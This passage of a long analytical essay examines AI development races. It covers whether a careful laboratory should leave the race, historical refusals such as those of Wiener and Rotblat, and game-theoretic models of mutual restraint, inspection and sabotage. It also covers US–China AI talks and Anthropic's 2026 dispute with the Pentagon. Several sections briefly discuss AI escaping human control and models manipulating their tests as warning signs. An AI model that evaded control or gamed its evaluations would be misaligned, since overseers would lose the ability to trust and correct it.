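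If a company drops out, its staff could join rivals and take their methods with them, start another laboratory, or work on safety for the public. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should leave the race and work only on advocacy or on alignment research that it gives away. But he acknowledges that dropping out could cost the many employees who hold shares a lot of money. Those who joined to build models might accept another company's offer.

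### How much delay would be enough

A small calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent if a careful laboratory stays. If it leaves, weaker safeguards elsewhere add three percentage points. Each month of delay takes away half a point, because researchers and governments can use the time to prepare. If leaving delays powerful AI by *d* months, the risk becomes

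20 + 3 − 0.5*d*

percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how the decision depends on *d*.

| Effect of leaving on the date | Risk if the laboratory stays | Risk if it leaves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months sooner | 20% | 24.5% | Stay |
| 2 months later | 20% | 22% | Stay |
| 6 months later | 20% | 20% | Neither |
| 12 months later | 20% | 17% | Leave |

People who agree about the danger can disagree about leaving because they expect it to cause different delays. A laboratory two months ahead of three similar rivals probably can't delay powerful AI by a year, but one that is far ahead and whose discoveries everyone else copies might be able to.

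A public exit can also change the answer by influencing policy. If it has a one-in-four chance of producing a law that cuts the risk by six percentage points, the average reduction is 1.5 points. The break-even delay then falls from six months to three. This calculation leaves out people who would die waiting for AI's medical benefits. Including them, at the rates used earlier, would raise the six-month figure only to about six and a half months.

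### The careful builder at the frontier

Amodei gives the main argument for staying in the industry. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the whole industry less risky than it would be without that company. Other laboratories could adopt the safety methods it published. Its responsible practices would attract talented people, and competitors would have to match those practices to recruit them. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

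He describes how it works in recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's success, but the 11 similar risk policies are some independent evidence that companies copy one another.

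A company can say without contradicting itself that it is replaceable as a builder of powerful models but not as a source of good safety practices. But the two roles are connected. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A laboratory far enough ahead to set the industry's standards can probably also determine how fast the industry moves.

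Critics reply that the argument for having a careful company build AI has led more companies to build it. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI was almost certainly coming anyway, so it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed the open letter calling for a pause. Each new company could say it would be more trustworthy than the existing ones, but it also increased the competition they faced.

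The competition affected safety as well as speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that after ChatGPT succeeded, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept with language models. Anthropic had finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, but the race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

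Carlsmith takes seriously the critics' objection that frontier companies, including Anthropic, are harmful by default because they intensify the race, bring powerful AI closer and may eventually deploy systems that destroy humanity. He thinks Anthropic will probably do more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he feels worse when he imagines the industry without it.

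The recruitment story and the history of new laboratories don't settle whether the industry is safer with Anthropic in it. Both effects are probably real, and nobody has compared their sizes. A company's behaviour can still show whether it takes its own argument seriously. If it builds only because others would, it should want a law that slows everyone down. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, asks why Anthropic has consistently opposed such rules. Williams and Freund also thought early in 2026 that the company was doing less to promote regulation than its own reasoning required. Amodei's November proposals for binding laws partly address their criticism.

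A careful developer should also say in advance what would make it stop building powerful AI, because it can always use the same reason for continuing to justify one more model. Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out when it should, given the commercial pressure to continue.

### Wiener and the missile paper

After the Second World War, a researcher at an aircraft company asked the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He thought the makers of the atomic bomb had shown that scientists end up giving unlimited power to the people they least trust to use it. According to Strand, in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, he also cancelled a talk at a conference on calculating machines because the military had funded it.

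Wiener knew that he was replaceable. He told the researcher to try the government, which owned the paper, and admitted that the man could get it with enough effort. He was glad the paper was hard to find, because this gave him a chance to raise the moral issue. In *Pure Science*, published in an American Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of "limited utility". Other engineers carried on, and by the end of the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union each had missiles that could reach the other.

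Wiener reasoned differently about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which he had helped to found. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that scientists could not suppress the new field, and that trying would leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He recommended explaining it to the public and working in areas far from war, such as physiology. He had tried to warn trade union leaders about automation, but found them unprepared for such a large question.

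Wiener's refusal resembles an AI researcher's resignation more than a laboratory's withdrawal. He controlled only one copy of one paper, while a laboratory has thousands of chips and a large share of the world's best engineers.

### Rotblat and the German bomb

The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would get one first. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies and were dying in their thousands every day fighting the Germans. By the end of the year it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat says that he then no longer had any reason to be there, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

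Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds at that point, according to Holdren in *Retrospective*. Many colleagues had joined for the same reason he did but stayed. Rotblat says the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

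Joseph Rotblat's decision to leave the Manhattan Project had no chance to influence his colleagues at Los Alamos, because the head of intelligence there forbade him to discuss his reasons. He told people instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949 with the help of stolen designs, so the American project had also helped a rival to build the bomb.

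The Manhattan Project is the closest historical case to the rivalry argument. Its scientists had strong reason to fear Germany, but by late 1944 Germany had dropped out of the race. The project continued because it had acquired other purposes. American AI companies would likewise have commercial reasons to continue if China stopped. The bomb differs from AI in that one government ran the project, kept it secret and had no customers for the result.

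Rotblat's refusal had more effect later. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Leaving the project early may not have been necessary for this work, since other Manhattan Project scientists stayed until the end and campaigned against nuclear weapons afterwards.

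### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stockpile and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The convention took effect in 1975.

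The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons.

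That disbelief matters for any AI developer or country that stops unilaterally, because a rival can copy its example only if the rival believes it has stopped. The Soviet Union had no way to check, and the convention did not provide for inspections. AI would be similarly hard to verify, because a data centre that serves ordinary customers can also train a military model.

But the United States gave up much less in 1969 than it would by giving up powerful AI. Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and America already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote British analysts who thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". They add that governments accepted a treaty without inspections because they didn't regard cheating as a critical threat. The United States therefore lost little by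 Nixon's decision, even though the Soviets cheated, and the decision helped to produce a ban that most of the world's states have joined.

### Weapons without a substitute

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, there is no clear case of great powers agreeing to stop developing an important weapon that nothing else could replace. The apparent exceptions are weak. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in space, but they had largely lost interest in doing so and could still develop the weapons. In a 1972 treaty they limited ballistic missile defences, which didn't yet work well. The United States withdrew when such defences began to look workable.

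This finding is partly a matter of interpretation. Once a country has given up a weapon, historians can usually find reasons to think that it was never very useful. There are also few cases, and governments may have abandoned some promising weapons so early that nobody remembers them. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that a major power would give up powerful AI alone, since no other technology could replace it in the country's economy and armed forces.

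The historical cases suggest that one person's refusal rarely stops a weapon that a government wants. Refusing can still serve a purpose, since Wiener and Rotblat both used their refusals to make a public argument, although Rotblat had to wait years to do so. The claim that "someone else will build it" also needs checking more than once, because the fear that Germany would build a bomb was reasonable when Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project but unfounded by the time he left.

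None of the cases involves a company with a large share of the world's capacity to build the technology. A laboratory that withdrew today might have more effect than Wiener or Rotblat, especially if it kept its chips, persuaded its safety researchers to stay and told the public what it had found. If it left quietly and let its rivals hire its staff and rent its chips, the field would lose little except that laboratory's caution.

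## When restraint between rivals can hold

Rivals who won't unilaterally stop building powerful AI might still agree to reciprocal restraint, in which each holds back only while the other does. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when such an agreement would last.

### One game, three results

Suppose two states must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build powerful AI. If only one builds, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build or neither does, each gets 0. Building also risks a disaster, such as AI escaping human control, in which each state would lose *D*, whoever caused it. The chance of disaster is 8 percent if one state builds and 10 percent if both do.

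If the rival holds back, a state that builds can expect

10 − 0.08*D*,

while a state that also holds back gets 0. Building is therefore better when *D* is below 125. If the rival builds, a state that builds too can expect −0.10*D*, and one that holds back can expect −10 − 0.08*D*. Building is then better when 0.02*D* is less than 10, so when *D* is below 500.

| Cost of disaster (*D*) | Rival holds back: build | Rival holds back: hold back | Rival builds: build | Rival builds: hold back |
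|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 | −10 | −18 |
| 300 | −14 | 0 | −30 | −34 |
| 600 | −38 | 0 | −60 | −58 |

Below 125, restraint cannot hold. The states are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI laboratories, and each does better by building whether or not the other builds. Between 125 and 500, restraint can hold but is fragile, because each state prefers to hold back only if its rival does. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable. Above 500, restraint holds without enforcement, because each state would rather lose the race than add two percentage points to the chance of disaster.

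In the fragile range, a state has to guess what its rival will do. Holding back is the better bet if the chance that the rival also holds back is at least

(10 − 0.02*D*) / 0.06*D*.

The two states need less trust in each other as their fear of disaster grows. The trust required falls from 78 percent when *D* is 150 to 50 percent when it is 200 and 22 percent when it is 300.

These numbers are illustrative, but each represents a belief that real officials hold. The 10 is how much they think the first builder could dominate the other side. *D* is how bad they think a disaster would be by comparison, so 125 means 12.5 times as bad as losing the race. The 8 percent is how likely they think one builder is to cause a disaster, and a second builder adds two percentage points. Halving both probabilities would double the thresholds to 250 and 1,000. Pete Hegseth, who worries more about moving slowly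 than about imperfect alignment, talks as if *D* is below the lower threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, put it far above the higher one.

Restraint also requires the people who make the decision to fear the disaster. Losing control of AI would hurt a president as much as anyone else, but a president who hoped to rule with AI would not see his own tyranny as a harm. Fear of unaccountable power therefore gives citizens a stronger reason for restraint than it gives their rulers.

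Mutual restraint is easier to sustain if a state can respond to cheating. Suppose *D* is 100 and both states have promised to hold back. A state that secretly builds alone can expect 2. If its rival finds out in time, the rival will build too, because it can expect −10 if it builds and −18 if it doesn't. Both states can then expect −10. If the chance of timely discovery is *q*, a state that cheats can expect 2 − 12*q*, which is negative once *q* exceeds one in six. Fairly modest inspections could therefore sustain an agreement that would fail without them.

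### More racers and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a well-known early model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of precautions from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The winner's level of precautions is the chance that its AI is safe.

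Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If two teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, the model gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. If they know everyone's skill, the average chance rises to 67 percent. With three teams, the chance is 67 percent without that knowledge and averages 75 percent with it.

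More information raises the risk because a leader can lose if its precautions exceed its lead. If it is 0.2 ahead and takes precautions above 0.2, for example, the runner-up can win by cutting corners. Teams that know they are nearly tied therefore take almost no precautions, while teams that don't know how close the race is take the precautions that suit an average race. More teams also raise the risk because the top two are then likely to be closer together.

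This suggests that inspections could be dangerous if they reveal too much. An inspector who tells Beijing exactly how near an American laboratory is to a breakthrough could set off a rush to finish first. It would be safer to report only whether the laboratory is keeping the agreement. But the model doesn't include agreements, and it assumes that disaster is no worse than losing to the most hated rival, an assumption that rules out self-enforcing restraint.

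### Racing as a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, allow for a much worse disaster. They take two assumptions from people who want America to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. If both hold, they argue, a race would invite a preventive attack and make a coup at home more likely. An AI that could defeat a great power's army would also be catastrophic if it escaped control.

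Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, as in the fragile range above. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state does better on average by cooperating if the chance that its rival will cooperate is above one in nine. Even quite poor verification could give each side that much confidence.

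A second example shows why a state might race anyway. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building to 5 percent would reverse the decision without any change in American values.

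Their conclusion depends heavily on how bad the dangers are. They suggest that both states would prefer restraint if there were any "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. That claim is too strong, because in the first game an 8 percent chance of a disaster ten times as bad as losing the race still leaves both states in a prisoner's dilemma. Political upheaval is also a weak deterrent for a leader who expects to prevail.

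### When one side is ahead

The United States leads China by some months, and this lead changes what each side risks by pausing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who each choose to race or pause. In the model, if a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes this danger but makes a state less likely to win. The model measures the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

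It produces four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, in Trust it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, and in Safe Harmony both pause. These three match, in order, the futile, fragile and self-enforcing ranges of the simple game. The fourth, Subversion, arises only when one side is well ahead. The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

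In the model, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of a safe victory when rivals are evenly matched, expect the winner to take everything, and are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires. If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Less certainty about who would win also lowers them.

Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice. It would pause whatever the laggard did once a catastrophe would be more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, but the laggard would keep racing until that ratio passed 3.6. Between those two thresholds, the leader's restraint would only help its rival. American negotiators who feared disaster might therefore have to offer China something for pausing, such as a share of AI's medical and economic benefits.

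Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards restraint because they increasingly see losing control of AI as dangerous. The paper cites opinion polls, the safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that people are worried, but reveals little about how Trump or Xi would weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of defeat. Two of the paper's seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban the paper defends.

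A more serious weakness is that the model assumes a pause ends with somebody building superintelligence perfectly safely. A real pause might leave researchers no closer to controlling the technology, and would then be worth much less. The states also choose only once, so the model can't show what happens when one of them breaks its promise halfway through the pause.

### Plan A and the shrinking time to respond

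*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies that problem and applies the results to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited clusters, and researchers would have to work openly.

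Plan A would not satisfy someone who wants accountable government before powerful AI. AI at the level of top human experts is already powerful, and governments and companies would control it throughout the five-year pause. The plan mainly gives researchers time to work on safety before stronger AI is built.

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets about four fifths of its progress from discoveries that spread from the leader. If it cheated on the first day of a pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less to copy as it closed in on a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. Although the visible gap between their models would stay the same, a follower that waited a year before cheating would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that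 waited two years would need 5.7.

The example values mutual restraint at 2.5 for each country, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. Cheating with a chance *q* of timely discovery is therefore worth

3.2 − 2.2*q*,

which is less than 2.5 if *q* is above about 32 percent. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the chance that high, which costs more. Each country gains only 1.5 from restraint compared with a race, so it won't pay more than that for inspections. In the example, the cost reaches this limit after 18.9 months.

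| Change to the example, which has a 36-month pause | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8, after which a cheat could not catch up before the pause ended |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
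| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

Gan chose these values and costs for illustration, so the direction of each change is more informative than the dates. An agreement lasts longer when inspections are cheaper and responses are quicker, and one is harder to start when the rivals are more equal. Export controls that keep China short of chips would therefore make a pause easier to keep, although they may also make China less willing to sign one. Because growth in computing power shortens the time an agreement can last, a treaty that also limited chip production should last longer. Plan A's 60-month pause would probably need several of these improvements.

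The 32 percent chance of discovery deters only a government that calculates carefully. A reckless leader who cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it.

Extreme danger can also weaken deterrence. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of risk, a leader that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that will probably end in catastrophe, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. The agreement could hold from about month 6 to month 10, so the two countries would have to rely on trust for the first six months.

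### What inspectors could and couldn't check

Large AI projects are hard to hide from satellites and electricity records because 100,000 advanced chips use well over 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Katzke and Futerman list whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips as other ways to check on such projects.

Inspectors could verify a country's declared chips without checking every one. If 2 percent of the declared chips were missing, a random check of 150 would find at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. But this check would not find chips that were never declared. To find those, inspectors would need factory and sales records going back years, and smuggled chips might not be in them.

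Verifying what the chips are doing is much harder, since a data centre that serves customers can also train models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that a rival would have to verify two things about the other side's AI: that the systems it knows about can't or won't do something dangerous, and that there are no other highly capable systems. Both are difficult. A developer could show inspectors a model that refuses to plan attacks, then easily retrain it after they left. Ruling out secret models might require tracking most of a country's computing power.

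The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose secrets that threaten a state's security. For example, a Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn which building to bomb to disable the army's drones. To limit this risk, Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping large training clusters away from the chips that run military AI. They think a treaty covering all AI would fail because armies and civilians use the same systems. But they think inspectors could identify a superintelligence project by its size, as long as training still needs huge data centres.

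In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige both to slow down. These signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, and sudden jumps in computing power. Negotiators might find it easier to agree on such signs than on a permanent limit on the pace of AI development. But only the jumps in computing power would be visible from outside a laboratory. Inspectors would need access to its staff and internal records to see the other signs.

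For inspectors, speed matters as much as access. In Gan's example, if a follower cheats a year into the pause, finding its hidden data centre ten months later is too late. The governments would also need time to argue about the findings.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that can't inspect its rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals could corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, and the threat of this would deter any state from trying.

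Suppose that, in the simple game, sabotage has an even chance of stopping a lone builder. That halves both the builder's expected gain and the risk of disaster, so building is still worthwhile when *D* is below 125. Sabotage deters only if being stopped also leaves the builder worse off than if it had never tried. If the builder loses equipment worth 4 when its project fails, the threshold falls to 75, and restraint becomes stable for states that put *D* between 75 and 125.

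The threat must also be believable. When *D* is 100, a state can expect to lose 18 if its rival builds alone. An attack with an even chance of success would cut that expected loss by 9, so the state should attack only if it expects to lose less than 9 to retaliation. Between nuclear powers, those losses could be enormous.

Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about whether fear of a rival's AI would lead to war. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider attacks quite likely, while Burdette and colleagues consider them very unlikely. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could race without provoking an attack only if its rivals didn't understand the technology, didn't know about the project or thought they could still win. They also cite war games in which the states that fell behind regularly used force. However, players in a war game risk nothing, and real leaders have usually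 been more cautious. The United States, for example, considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it.

Sabotage is a poor substitute for an agreement in other ways too. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack everybody can see, while an AI saboteur has to act before the rival finishes, on uncertain intelligence about how close it is. A mistake could start a war over an ordinary commercial model. The threat of sabotage also encourages states to bury or scatter their data centres, which would make inspections harder. It may be most useful as a backstop to an agreement, since a government that knows its secret project could be destroyed has another reason not to start one.

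### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A country that is ahead could make an attack less likely by promising not to use its advantage to destroy or subjugate others. Patell and Guest call this restraint, meaning restraint in using powerful AI, not in building it. In the simple game, a believable promise reduces what a state expects to lose by holding back. If that loss fell from 10 to 4, the value of *D* above which the state would prefer to hold back, even against a lone builder, would fall from 500 to 200.

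A promise of restraint is hard to make believable, because a government that planned to dominate the world would make the same promise, wait until it was strong enough and then break it. Spending money to show good faith doesn't help much, because an aggressor would gladly spend it too. Foreign governments also have to judge how future leaders would behave with far more power than any leader has had before.

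Promises are more believable if breaking them would badly hurt whoever made them. Patell and Guest suggest that America could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If America attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The loss would have to be huge to outweigh the rewards of world domination, and an aggressive America might take the chips back by force. But the host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so America would have to strike the host and the rival at once.

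America could also try to make domination impossible. It could train its models to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help attack them. But nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and foreigners couldn't easily check that every American model had the same training. A model that refuses to design weapons might also still make scientific discoveries that lead to them. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. They regard both these weapons and the chips held abroad as speculative.

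They are more hopeful about ordinary uncertainty, where China doesn't know whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether America will gain it first or what America would do with it. American promises might then only need to make domination seem somewhat less likely until China can catch up, and several weak measures together might achieve that.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. At their September summit in Washington, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments then announced a channel for handling AI incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would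 meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the dialogue would cover benefits as well as risks.

An incident channel could prevent a war that neither side wanted. If Chinese AI agents escaped from a test and attacked American hospitals, Beijing could call Washington to say it had not ordered the attack. The call would be more convincing if Beijing also handed over the agents' records. But a channel doesn't let either side check what the other is building, so it does little to reveal cheating on a pause.

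The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump still rejected global regulation of AI, and Xi again called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

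The governments' written commitment is therefore mostly to talk. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments wrote in their accounts of a meeting between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wider promise that Bessent described would matter more, but it is also vaguer. For example, a human with two seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine would still be "involved" in the decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

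None of these steps involves limits on training, chip counts or inspections. New American restrictions on AI chips were already straining relations by the time the Shenzhen meeting ended, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Still, negotiators need to meet regularly before they can agree on inspections, and the two countries now have a reason to do so.

### Whether open governments make better promises

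A government that answers to its own people may find it easier to convince foreigners that it will keep its word. If a president broke a treaty in secret, journalists or whistleblowers might expose it, Congress could cut off funding and voters could punish him. Political scientists call the harm a leader suffers for breaking his word an audience cost. An American laboratory would also struggle to hide a large project from its own employees, over a thousand of whom signed the July appeal for pacing.

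Accountability can also change what a government wants. A government that answers to its citizens should share their fear of misuse at home, so it might hold back from building powerful AI where a dictator would not. It will do so only if voters fear AI more than they fear losing to China.

Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs would be large enough. American voters might not mind if a president broke a promise to an adversary and the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish a country that cheats by refusing to deal with it later, but they would have little power over one that dominated the world.

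Elections also make promises less durable. In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to it. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether the next president would respect an AI agreement. Xi faces no election and could keep a policy for longer, but nobody in China can safely expose him if he cheats. The Soviet Union, which was just as closed, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning such weapons.

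American oversight is weakest for the programmes that would worry China most. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees of Congress about covert action. But in "extraordinary circumstances" he can limit this to eight senior members, and he can delay telling even them if he later explains why. Patell and Guest suggest closing such loopholes and requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. That requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have required consultation only for combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week. It would not have covered a cyberattack by AI agents, which could be over in an hour and involve no soldiers.

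These reforms would serve Americans as well as reassure China. Foreign inspections could also help Congress, since an inspector's report on a military data centre might reveal a project that the government had hidden from legislators. They would have to insist on seeing the report, because governments often keep the details of arms inspections secret.

One side's openness can't sustain a bargain by itself. Suppose *D* is 200, so each state needs to be at least 50 percent confident that the other will hold back. American newspapers, courts and hearings might make China 70 percent confident, while Chinese secrecy leaves America only 30 percent confident. America would then build, and China, expecting this, would build too, although both would have preferred to stop. To prevent that, inspectors would need to see more in China than in America, and China would probably call those terms unequal.

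## When a company refuses its own government

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision. The Trump administration responded by trying to cut the company off from all government business. This is the closest case to withholding AI from a government because of how it might use the power. But Anthropic refused only those two uses and was willing to sell the Pentagon almost everything else.

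### What each side wanted

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard one of the two lawsuits that followed, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Pentagon staff could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but the contract terms had always ruled out the two disputed uses. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms and couldn't see what the staff asked the model to do.

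In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, one on autonomous weapons and one on surveillance. Amodei defended the first because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill. He defended the second because Anthropic believed that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

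The Pentagon feared that a supplier would interfere with its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

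### What the law already forbade

"All lawful uses" covers more than it seems to. The Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and intelligence agencies need a court's approval to wiretap people inside the country, but agencies can buy information. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought location data from phones, including Americans', and did not think it needed a warrant.

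In a brief supporting Anthropic, two American civil-liberties groups described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and warned of the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026). An AI system given a million people's location records could work out where each of them slept, worshipped and protested, and the Pentagon might not need a new law to use such a system.

No American statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define an appropriate level, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whether a person or a machine chooses the target.

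Anthropic was therefore right that the law left large gaps, especially on surveillance. Whether a company should fill them is a separate matter.

### How the government responded

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

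Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth told everyone who did business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, his order would have barred a caterer that supplied an army base from using Claude to plan its menus. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order.

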